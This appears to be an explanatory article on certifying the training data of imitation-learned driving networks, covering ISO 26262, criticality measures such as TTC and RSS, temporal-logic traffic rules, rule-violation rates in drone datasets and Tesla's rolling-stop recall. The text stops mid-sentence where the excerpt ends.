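# Validating training data as a safety requirement for learned driving

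## Why would training data need to be certified?

Some automated vehicles rely on neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. Validating the training data means checking those recordings before the network learns from them. Safety certification was developed for software whose intended behaviour engineers had specified in advance. A network of this kind has at most a partial specification, because much of what it should do is shown only in the examples. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, therefore proposed that certification also cover the data, with a guarantee that no risky driving was used to teach the car its manoeuvres.

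### From recordings to a driving policy

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. In supervised learning, developers supply inputs with the outputs they want, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

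Imitation learning applies this to behaviour. A car records short clips of driving, and each clip yields pairs of a situation and the action the driver took in it. The network learns to output the driver's action when given the situation. The trained network is a driving policy, a function that maps a description of the traffic, or raw sensor signals, to a manoeuvre or a trajectory. Cheng and colleagues examined a motion predictor for motorways that takes a description as input. Its 84 inputs cover the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration, which shows how likely it is, for example, that the car will slow slightly and move one lane to the left.

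Plain imitation learning does not distinguish good driving from bad. If a driver in the training data cuts in sharply in front of a lorry, training adjusts the weights towards cutting in, just as it adjusts them towards keeping a distance when a driver keeps one.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*. They describe the change from ordinary programming to machine learning as a move from deduction, in which programmers write the rules that govern a system, to induction, in which a learning algorithm generates the rules from data. They conclude that the word "specification" now has to cover the data and the learning process too. Under the definition they use, certification is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements, so a third party can't certify a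 learned system without requirements for its data and learning process.

### How ISO 26262 gets from a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers following it start by identifying hazards, which are events or states that could lead to a crash. They assess the risk of each hazard and assign it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D means the highest risk and requires the most rigorous development. They then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then hardware and software requirements. They write code only after these requirements are in place.

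In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues worked through the first of these steps for an emergency brake in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. A car that brakes hard for no reason risks a collision with the traffic behind it, so the safety goal is to prevent unintended activation of the brake. "Unintended" is too vague to test, so engineers refine the goal into a requirement such as not braking when the system has detected no obstacle. Each level of refinement is the specification for the level below and has its own tests. Engineers call this scheme the V-model because it is usually drawn as a V, with the refinements running down the left side and the tests running up the right.

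The resulting documentation goes into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) use the industry's term, "safety case", and list its contents: the hazards, the safety goals, the path of refinement, the results of verification and testing, and an argument that the hazards and requirements are complete enough. For an automated vehicle, the stated use is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its designers intend it for.

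Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. A product can meet a specification that is wrong, as a case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009 showed. An airbag's designers had represented "accident" as acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. Spanfelner and colleagues note that no fault in the implementation caused it. The software met its specification, so verification would not have revealed the problem.

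### One rule, written down and not written down

A driving program may have a rule that the car must not move left when another car is alongside on the left. In code, this is a single condition that makes the planner reject any leftward motion if the space on the left is occupied. A reviewer can trace that line to the hazard it addresses, a side collision, and to the tests that check it, one with a car on the left and one without. If the rule is wrong, someone can edit the line.

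Suppose that a developer has only driving clips, and that in many of them a car is alongside on the left and the driver stays in lane. None of the clips states the rule against moving left when a car is there. A network trained on them may learn that rule, or it may learn another regularity that also fits the clips, such as staying in lane whenever traffic is dense. The second would fail on an otherwise empty road with a single car alongside, where the rule is needed. If a few of the drivers squeezed left anyway, the network learns from those clips in the same way as from the rest. The clips act as an implicit specification of part of the intended behaviour, and anyone who adds or deletes a clip changes that specification, usually without knowing it.

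A little notation makes the difference exact. Salay and Czarnecki write a partial specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Let *L*(*x*) mean that situation *x* has a car alongside on the left, let *v*(*a*) be the leftward velocity of action *a*, let *τ* be the largest velocity that counts as harmless, and let *F* be the network. The written rule is

for every possible situation *x*: if *L*(*x*), then *v*(*F*(*x*)) ≤ *τ*.

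The corresponding check on the data is

for each recorded pair (*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), *i* = 1, …, *N*: if *L*(*x*ᵢ), then *v*(*a*ᵢ) ≤ *τ*.

A condition of the second kind, which a computer can evaluate on every example, is a data predicate. Checking it takes little compute, since it needs only *N* evaluations. But the predicate covers what *N* drivers did, while the written rule covers what the network would do in any situation, so training data can satisfy the predicate without the network satisfying the rule.

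Before 2017, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research had observed that the specification sits inside the data. In their slides, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, they wrote that the requirements and high-level design of an autonomous system "are implicit in training data", and listed this among the problems that arise when engineers try to fit full autonomy into the V-model. Cheng and colleagues added a demand on the developer.

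### The proposal of Cheng and colleagues

Cheng and colleagues find that the process rules of existing certification are meant to show an assessor that the specification is valid and that the implementation is understandable and correct. Conventional engineering has an established way to show each of these three things, but all three methods are hard to apply to a neural network.

*Implementation understandability* normally rests on traceability, meaning that an assessor can follow a requirement to the code that implements it. In a neural network, layers of neurons transform long lists of numbers, and no particular neuron corresponds to a particular requirement. Cheng and colleagues propose tracing neurons to features instead, by associating individual neurons with the conditions under which they become active. They report that in their case study, techniques such as deconvolution, which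 projects a neuron's activity back onto the input, provided only partial understandability.

The conventional evidence for *implementation correctness* is extensive testing, with a criterion for when to stop. A common criterion is Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. Cheng and colleagues argue that meeting this criterion for a neural network is either trivial or intractable, depending on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's sum into its output. With arctangent, no neuron contains an if-then-else branch, so a single test satisfies MC/DC. With ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron contains a branch, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Forty neurons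 allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

The ReLU half of this argument is less rigorous than the other half. MC/DC as engineers normally apply it requires each branch to go both ways at some point, which is far less than covering every combination of branches, so a moderate number of tests might satisfy it. Meeting the criterion would still show very little about driving. Spanfelner and colleagues had made that complaint five years earlier, arguing that testing each neuron establishes that each one works as a neuron should but supports no conclusion about the safety goal.

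In place of coverage, Cheng and colleagues want formal analysis, a mathematical proof that the network respects whatever written rules do exist. They encoded their motorway network as a set of linear constraints over whole and real numbers and had a solver search for the largest leftward velocity the network could suggest with a vehicle on its left. (The paper's abstract gives the mirror image of this rule, for the right lane.)

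The remaining aspect is *specification validity*, which engineers ordinarily establish through prototypes, design reviews and acceptance tests. For a network, Cheng and colleagues treat the specification as a combination of training data, which determines what output should follow which input, and classical specifications such as traffic and safety rules. The knowledge in the data is implicit, but it is still part of the specification, so somebody has to validate it. Developers should train only on sanitised data, from which they have removed or corrected the examples that fail a stated safety check. For driving, the paper states the guarantee as "no data containing risky driving has been introduced for training the maneuver of vehicles".

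Data validation is the least developed of the three additions. Cheng and colleagues report that they validated their training data before formal verification, but they describe no procedure and give no count of what the check found. They did not treat the check as sufficient and proposed it together with formal proof. Their results support using both, since not every network they trained on the same data had the safety property.

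### The objection: a training set is not a specification

Spanfelner and colleagues had examined the same gap in 2012, starting from the standard, and their analysis gives less support to the idea that data can serve as a specification. In the emergency brake example, the refinement "do not brake if the system has detected no obstacle" works until someone has to state what an obstacle looks like to a camera or a radar. No complete description exists, so the engineers collect samples, perhaps thousands of hours of classified driving, and fit a general-purpose model to them. The chain of refinement breaks at that point, because the remaining software requirements describe a learning algorithm that could serve almost any purpose. Engineers can verify that they have implemented the algorithm correctly, but not that the result meets the safety goal, because nobody has turned the goal into requirements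 for inputs outside the sample.

Their example of what can go wrong is a straight line fitted to a few closely spaced points from a sine wave. The line may match those points very well, but it is wrong away from them, and adjusting its slope will never turn it into a sine wave. Someone who had only the points could not tell that the line was wrong elsewhere.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) took up this argument in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, the same year that Cheng and colleagues made their proposal. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers fully specify a component's behaviour and can check each refinement against its specification. Using a training set in place of a specification violates this assumption because a training set is necessarily incomplete. It may also be unrepresentative, and even a representative set may contain too few safety-critical cases, which tend to be rare. Training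 does not fix these problems. A trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the algorithm, so its agreement with that set is not independent evidence that it behaves correctly.

Salay and Czarnecki argued in a 2018 report that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a set of cases that may be infinite, which no finite list of examples does. They also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262 remains usable when a component lacks a specification or a readable implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. For a component with a readable implementation but no specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. For one with a specification but an unreadable implementation, the shares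 are 26% and 97%. They gave no figure for a component that lacks both, which is roughly the case for a driving policy learned purely from clips.

None of these critics opposed using machine learning in cars. Spanfelner and colleagues would accept an incomplete model if its developer could estimate from statistically adequate tests how often it violates the safety goal, compare that with an agreed tolerable rate, and continue monitoring after release. Salay and colleagues proposed setting requirements for the data. A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. They can then write detailed requirements for the training, validation and test sets, collect the data and verify it against those requirements. Because the data cannot be complete, Salay and colleagues substitute coverage, the degree to which the data contains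 the kinds of situation the vehicle must handle, much as software testers already do. They also add partial specifications of behaviour where possible. For example, specifying that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall rules out some false detections.

Salay and Czarnecki turned this into draft wording for the standard. Software safety requirements for a learned component would have two parts: the strongest partial specification of behaviour that anyone can formulate, and a specification of the data set. Developers would then have to verify the data against its specification and quantify the remaining uncertainty. The data should also cover the more dangerous inputs more thoroughly, so that the error rate is lowest where errors would do the most harm.

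The idea of writing data requirements has since spread. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a University of York method for building assurance cases for machine-learning components. Developers using AMLAS derive data requirements from the safety requirements and write a report justifying that the data requirements are sufficient. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) maps each safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to a requirement on the dataset. For example, a car that will operate at night needs night-time recordings. ISO has published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

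Writing such requirements is still hard. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 practitioners at five companies, participants had difficulty specifying requirements up front, and they named data and annotation specifications among the problems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still treats the specification bottleneck as the first challenge for the field. It suggests that large pretrained models draft candidate requirements and predicates, which formal checks, empirical evidence and human reviewers would then have to confirm.

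### Where the two positions part

Cheng and colleagues agree on much with Salay and colleagues. Both groups give up on a complete written specification for learned functions, keep whatever partial rules engineers can write, and want someone to check the data before it counts as evidence of safety. Salay and Czarnecki list checking that the data conforms to a partial specification as one of that specification's uses, which is in effect a data predicate.

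Cheng and colleagues treat the data as a new kind of specification, so the developer *validates* it by asking whether anyone wants the behaviour it expresses. Salay and colleagues treat it as a product that needs its own specification, and the developer *verifies* it against that. In practice, a developer taking the first approach looks for examples that should not be there, while one taking the second looks mainly for examples that are missing. A dataset can pass either check and fail the other. Ten thousand hours of motorway driving in which no car came alongside on the left would satisfy the data predicate above, since its "if" never applies, but would teach the network nothing about the rule. An empty dataset would satisfy it too. Conversely, a dataset that covers every situation in the ODD may include a few hundred reckless lane changes.

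The two groups also had different systems in mind. The inputs to Cheng and colleagues' network are already named quantities, such as the nearest vehicle on each side, so a computer can evaluate "a car is alongside on the left" directly. Salay and colleagues worried mostly about perception, where the input is an array of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki show that one can define a standing pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, but that "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". A policy that drives directly from camera images has the same problem. Before anyone can test its training clips against the lane-change rule, something has to recognise the neighbouring car, probably another learned component with its own errors. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such end-to-end designs.

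Salay and Czarnecki's draft requirements also include a clause that engineers should program a safety requirement, not train it, whenever they can specify it completely. This weakens the lane-change example as a case for validating data. Given a reliable list of surrounding vehicles, the rule about the left lane can be specified completely, so on this view it belongs in conventional code that confines the network to known safe behaviour, whatever the clips contain. Salay and colleagues thought some such protection unavoidable at the higher ASILs, where they doubted that a better training set alone could ever bring the error rate low enough. Validating the data therefore matters most for behaviour that nobody can write down as a rule, such as judging how small a gap is too small to merge into on a wet road. The word "risky" in the guarantee, which Cheng and colleagues did not define, is also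 hardest to define for such behaviour.

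## What counts as a risky manoeuvre, and how common is it in recorded driving?

To guarantee that a dataset contains no risky driving, a developer needs a definition of "risky" that a computer can test on every clip. One option is a criticality measure, which is a number for how close the traffic came to a crash, with a threshold set by the developer. Another is a traffic rule written as a formula. A recorded action then counts as a risky manoeuvre if it crosses the threshold or breaks the rule in the situation where the driver took it. How common risky manoeuvres are depends heavily on the measure or rule chosen. In one set of German motorway recordings, the share of vehicles that broke a given rule ranged from zero to 37% across the rules tested, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one.

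### Measures of closeness to a crash

Crashes are too rare to be the test of whether a manoeuvre is risky. If only clips containing an accident counted as risky, almost every reckless lane change would count as safe. Traffic researchers therefore also study conflicts, which are situations that could have become crashes, an approach General Motors popularised in 1968. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reviews more than thirty ways to measure how critical such a situation is, and defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues.

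When one car follows another in the same lane, *d* is the gap between them in metres, and *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars in metres per second.

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until the two cars would touch if both carried on as predicted. If the prediction is that neither changes speed, then

TTC = *d* / (*v* − *u*) when *v* > *u*, and infinite otherwise.

Hayward introduced time to collision (TTC) in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as the most used criticality measure. TTC fails on tailgating, because two cars both travelling at 30 m/s with 10 m between them have an infinite TTC, although the rear driver could hardly react if the front car braked. It also works poorly at junctions. Westhofen and colleagues explain that a simple model, which treats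 each car as a point, almost never predicts that two crossing cars will be at the same spot at exactly the same moment, so TTC is infinite even for a near miss.

*Time headway* is the time the rear car needs to reach the front car's present position, *d* / *v*. It identifies the tailgater, whose headway is a third of a second, and authorities in several countries use it to set recommended gaps and fines. But it doesn't depend on the speed of the car in front. A driver at 30 m/s has a headway of two seconds whether the car 60 m ahead is moving or stopped at the end of a queue.

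*Required deceleration* separates those two drivers. If the front car holds its speed, the rear car must brake at

(*v* − *u*)² / (2*d*)

to avoid hitting it. This comes to zero behind the moving car and 7.5 m/s² behind the queue, which is close to emergency braking. The tailgater's value is also zero, so the measure shares that weakness with TTC. It also takes no account of the road surface, and a deceleration that is easy on dry asphalt may be impossible on ice. The brake threat number corrects for this by dividing the required deceleration by the most the car can achieve. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

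*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is for crossing paths. When two road users pass through the same patch of road, such as the middle of a junction,

PET = (time at which the second enters the patch) − (time at which the first leaves it).

Suppose a driver notices a cyclist late, brakes as hard as possible, stops half a metre short of the cyclist's path and sets off again four seconds after the cyclist has cleared it. The post-encroachment time (PET) is more than four seconds, about the same as for a driver who waited patiently. If the driver never enters the cyclist's path, the PET is undefined.

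TTC, headway and required deceleration have a value at every instant, so a developer also has to decide how to combine several seconds of values into one rating for a clip. Suppose the TTC threshold is 2 s, and TTC dips to 1.4 s for a tenth of a second in one clip but stays at 1.6 s for five seconds in another. The first clip is worse if clips are rated by their lowest TTC, but the second is fifty times worse if they are rated by time below the threshold. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which way of summarising is best. They also warn that a TTC filter on motorway data is unlikely to find every critical scenario, and they recommend computing several measures.

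### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The measures so far are based either on what would happen if traffic carried on as it is or on what happened in the end. A tailgater is at risk because the car in front might do something else. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) includes that possibility in its definition of a safe gap. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and starts from the legal duty of care. Drivers could never set off if they had to prepare for everything other people might physically do. Careful drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and RSS states those assumptions as numbers.

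For one car behind another, the assumed worst case has three parts:

- The front car brakes at *B*, the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect.
- For a response time *ρ*, the rear car doesn't brake and may even accelerate at *a*.
- The rear car then brakes at *b*, which is less than *B*, until it stops.

The front car travels *u*²/(2*B*) before it stops. The rear car travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² during the response time, by which point its speed is *v* + *aρ*, and then (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) while braking. Because the rear car brakes less hard, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car therefore stays clear if the gap at the start is larger than

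*d*ₘᵢₙ = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31 m before it starts to brake, and the front car needs 56.25 m to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 m, so the safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 85 m, and the safe distance is about 60 m. The same driver, following at 66 m, is therefore classed as risky if the assumed braking is 4 m/s² and safe if it is 6 m/s².

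The measures give the following values for three gaps, with the rear car at 30 m/s throughout:

| Situation | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration | RSS distance, rear braking 6 m/s² | RSS distance, rear braking 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m behind a car at 30 m/s | infinite | 0.3 s | 0 | 60 m | 103 m |
| 66 m behind a car at 30 m/s | infinite | 2.2 s | 0 | 60 m | 103 m |
| 60 m from a stationary queue | 2 s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | 116 m | 159 m |

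Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. If a developer assumes that the front car can brake arbitrarily hard, the formula treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Assuming gentler braking allows closer driving, but cars will sometimes brake harder than assumed, and then the guarantee fails. They argue that regulators should set the values, and that these can differ between wet and dry roads and between human drivers and machines.

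That last allowance makes training data harder to validate, because a human made the recording and a machine will copy it. With rear braking of 6 m/s², the safe distance at 30 m/s is 60 m for a response time of 1 s but only about 31 m for a response time of 0.3 s. Following at 40 m is therefore risky for the person who drove the recorded car but may be acceptable for the car that learns from the clip. The machine's values seem more relevant to a guarantee about what the network learns, provided that the car does respond that quickly. A developer would have to state which set of values the audit used.

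RSS can also flag the wrong driver. When a car cuts in 20 m ahead of another at motorway speed, the gap is unsafe, but the driver behind did not cause it. The full model treats the rear car as behaving correctly if it makes the required "proper response", which means braking after the response time until the gap is safe again. But the version that Westhofen and colleagues list as a criticality measure compares only the lengthwise and sideways distances with their safe minimums. A filter built on that version alone would remove clips of drivers who responded correctly to a cut-in.

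### Traffic rules as formulas

A traffic code prohibits many things that no distance measure covers, such as overtaking on the wrong side. It also uses vague terms, such as "sufficient distance", that someone has to define before a computer can evaluate them. In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues defined such terms for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They restated rules from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions in plain but exact language that lawyers could check. They then translated each rule into metric temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In this notation, G means "at every moment from now on" and O means "at some moment in the past", and either can carry a time limit.

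The safe-distance rule requires a car to always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds. Without this exception, a driver would be blamed for being too close when another vehicle cut in. The safe distance is calculated using the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula with the acceleration term set to zero.

Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, added rules for junctions. The one for stop signs is, slightly simplified,

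G( (passing the stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) ⇒ O( G₍₀₋₃ ₛ₎(stop line ahead ∧ standing still) ) ).

The formula requires a car to stand still in front of the line for three seconds before passing a stop sign, unless a working traffic light controls the junction. Standing still means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s, and the car must be less than a metre from the line. The researchers chose these numbers. In the translation they use, the law requires only that the driver stop and give way. A driver who stops for two seconds, or stops two metres before the line, violates the formula, although most people would say that the driver had stopped.

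One way to handle such vagueness is to write each rule twice, as a team working with a car manufacturer and a law firm did when formalising 111 German motorway rules (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). One version detects driving that certainly complies with the rule, and the other detects driving that certainly violates it. Driving that satisfies neither version stays undecided. In a dataset, human reviewers would judge the undecided clips, which seems better than using a threshold to force a decision. The team tested its checks on simulated traffic, so the work does not estimate how many clips would be undecided in real recordings.

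More traffic rules are being formalised, but the set is still incomplete. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no comprehensive set in the literature. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates a class of critical motorway scenarios from an international standard into temporal logic. It uses the RSS distance to define danger, so its results depend on the same parameters as the example above. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) includes work that uses a large language model to do the translation.

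### How often recorded drivers break the rules

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from highD, a dataset that researchers recorded with drones above German motorways. The shares that broke each rule in highD follow from the compliance rates they report:

| Motorway rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
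| Keep to the speed limit | 22.1% |
| No unnecessary hard braking | 5.1% |
| No passing on the right | 0.8% |
| Do not impede traffic | 0.2% |
| No stopping, turning or reversing; keep an emergency lane free | 0% |
| At least one of these | 63.4% |

The zeros are not very informative, because no one stopped or reversed in these recordings and no situation arose in which drivers had to form an emergency lane. The individual shares add up to 65.3%, barely more than the 63.4% of vehicles that broke at least one rule, so few vehicles broke more than one. Most drivers who followed too closely, for example, did not also speed. A developer who removed every vehicle with a violation would lose nearly two-thirds of the dataset, because the violations are spread across many drivers.

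The distance rule was also lenient. The researchers assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s and almost equal braking, 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. For two cars at 30 m/s, this gives a safe distance of about 11 m, compared with 60 m or 103 m in the RSS example. With a reaction time of one second, more realistic for the human drivers in the recordings, the safe distance would be about 32 m.

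Differences in speed probably explain part of why more than a third of vehicles fail such a generous test. A car at 30 m/s coming up behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs about 30 m under the same formula, and many drivers get closer than that before they pull out to overtake. The formula was supposed to settle whether those clips show recklessness or ordinary overtaking. Each trajectory lasts only several seconds, and following the same vehicles for an hour could only have raised the shares.

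Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff studied junctions using two sites from inD, a similar drone dataset. Almost all vehicles gave way where the priority rules required it and when turning left across oncoming traffic. About 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule, but that figure includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign, which were most of the vehicles in the recordings. If fewer than half the vehicles passed a sign and 10% of all vehicles broke the rule, then more than 20% of those that passed a sign broke it. If only a quarter passed one, the share would be 40%. Most drivers who broke the rule rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

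The same paper reports that about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but those vehicles were simulated and behaved randomly, so the figure is not evidence about human drivers. The real recordings come from overhead cameras on a few German roads, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for a fleet in another country. The recordings do show that rule-breaking in ordinary traffic can be far too common for a developer to treat it as a handful of outliers.

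### Four awkward clips

Suppose that a pallet slides off a lorry in the next lane and lands 20 m in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of 15.6 m/s², more than the tyres of an ordinary car can provide, so the driver swerves across a solid line onto the empty hard shoulder. Thresholds on TTC, sideways acceleration and line crossing would all flag the clip. Yet swerving was the best option, and one of the five rules behind RSS requires drivers to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. The thresholds measure how critical the situation was, but choosing training examples requires judging what the driver did. A fairer test would compare the driver's action with the alternatives. Westhofen and colleagues describe an index that comes close to this by calculating how demanding the easiest way out of a situation would be. If the driver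 took something like the easiest way out, the situation was critical but the manoeuvre was not risky. However, if the driver had been tailgating the lorry, the swerve would have resulted from earlier bad driving, which a clip starting with the falling pallet would not show.

A driver may cross a solid centre line to leave two metres of space beside a cyclist when nothing is coming the other way. A data predicate against crossing solid lines would remove a clip of this pass but keep one of a driver squeezing past within the lane. A predicate for sideways clearance would remove the squeeze and keep the wide pass. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point to rulebooks, which rank traffic rules for cases where keeping one means breaking another. If clearance ranks above the line, the wide pass is better than the squeeze. But the driver could have kept both rules by staying behind the cyclist,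 perhaps for several kilometres, so the wide pass is acceptable only if the ranking also gives some weight to making progress. Their junction rules don't help with this case because they leave out cyclists and pedestrians.

The two kinds of test give different results for speeding with the flow of traffic. If the limit is 28 m/s and everyone drives at 33 m/s, a car that matches their speed isn't closing on any other car, so its TTC is infinite. If it keeps to the limit, the cars behind close on it at 5 m/s. Speeding therefore looks safer by the criticality measures, even though a car at 33 m/s has 39% more kinetic energy to dissipate in a crash. Under the German motorway formulas, the speeder breaks the rule. The formula against impeding traffic doesn't provide an exception, because it defines slowness relative to the permitted speed, not other drivers' speeds. A developer has to decide whether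 "risky" includes everything unlawful. Some regulators refer to a "competent and careful human driver", but that standard doesn't specify whether such a driver would keep to the limit.

Careless driving that ends well comes in two forms, which a developer should treat differently. In the first, a driver looks at a phone for three seconds while following at a generous distance. No measure will flag the clip, but this may not matter, because the recorded action is the one an attentive driver would have taken. In the second, a driver enters a blind junction at full speed and nobody happens to be there. The clip contains no accident, and TTC and PET can't be calculated without a second road user, but the action is still bad and a network can copy it. The driver would break the RSS rule to be careful where visibility is limited, but applying that rule requires knowing what the driver could see.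 Drone footage of the junction may show an empty side road that a hedge hid from the car.

### The stop-sign case

Failing to stop fully at a stop sign is a small matter compared with blind junctions, but it is the best-known case of a conflict between a developer's data and the law. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). On 20 October 2020, it released software with a "rolling stop" function to drivers in a limited trial called FSD Beta. The function let cars go through all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without stopping.

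The function was explicit enough for Tesla to list its conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driver had to have switched the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car must have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

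This looks like an attempt to define when breaking the rule is harmless, and most criticality measures would also rate the manoeuvre as harmless, since there is no one nearby to hit. However, The Drive noted that most US states require a full stop, although no federal rule covers rolling stops. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla said that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function, which it disabled through a software update. Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, described the recall as proactive. That description slightly overstates Tesla's initiative, since the decision followed two meetings with the regulator.

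A second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. According to Fortune (2023), the notice gave failing to come to a complete stop as one example of how the system might act unsafely around intersections.

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car with version 12 of the software. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports his claim that no line of code made this version stop at stop signs. It had learned to do so from videos of people driving Teslas. Tesla could therefore no longer identify a function, list its conditions and disable it, as it had the year before. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team and was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of humans actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the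 sign because regulators insisted. During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and continued.

The 0.5% figure is Tesla's own claim. Kothari doesn't report how a stop was defined, the sample size or the method, and Tesla had an interest in a low number because it had just been through two recalls involving incomplete stops. The inD recordings can't be used to check the figure, because they come from another country and most of the recorded vehicles didn't face a stop sign. The definition of a stop could alone change the figure substantially. A test that requires three seconds below 0.1 m/s within a metre of the line will find far fewer full stops than one that accepts any momentary halt near the junction.

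If the claim is right, though, a developer with 200,000 clips of cars at stop signs would have 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 in which the driver did what the law requires. The other 199,000 would show some version of a rolling stop, and plain imitation learning would teach the network to do the same. Removing them would satisfy the guarantee that Cheng and colleagues asked for, but it would discard 99.5% of the examples.

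The 1,000 lawful clips might also be unrepresentative. People have the strongest reason to stop completely when someone is crossing in front of them. If most of the remaining clips show this, a network could learn to stop for cross traffic and not for the sign, even though every example it trained on was lawful.

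## How are risky examples found and removed?

Once a developer has defined "risky", a computer can test every clip in the dataset, reviewers can look at the doubtful ones, and the developer can delete or change any clips that fail. The test takes little compute, but it relies on positions and speeds that people or software reconstructed from sensor data. If the reconstruction misses a road user, the clip usually looks safer than it was. Little published evidence shows how much the filtering improves the trained policy.

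### The guarantee as a formula

Let *D* be the dataset, made up of pairs (*x*, *a*) of a situation and the action the driver took in it. For a single rule, the guarantee is

for every (*x*, *a*) in *D*: if *φ*(*x*), then *ψ*(*a*),

where *φ* is a condition on the situation and *ψ* is a condition on the action. The rule of Cheng and colleagues about a car alongside has this form. A motorway lane change needs at least one more rule, because a car further back in the left lane may be approaching fast. A developer could choose these conditions:

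- *φ*(*x*): a car is behind in the left lane, and its TTC would be below 2 s if the recorded car were already in that lane.
- *ψ*(*a*): the leftward velocity is at most 0.3 m/s.

Limits that vary with the situation, such as a safe distance that grows with speed, go into *φ*, so *ψ* remains a simple test of the action. A rule about a sequence of events, such as standing still before passing a stop sign, fits the same form if *x* includes the last few seconds.

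A computer can check the rule on every example because the dataset is finite. But it has only the recorded situation *x̂* and the recorded action *â*, so what it establishes is

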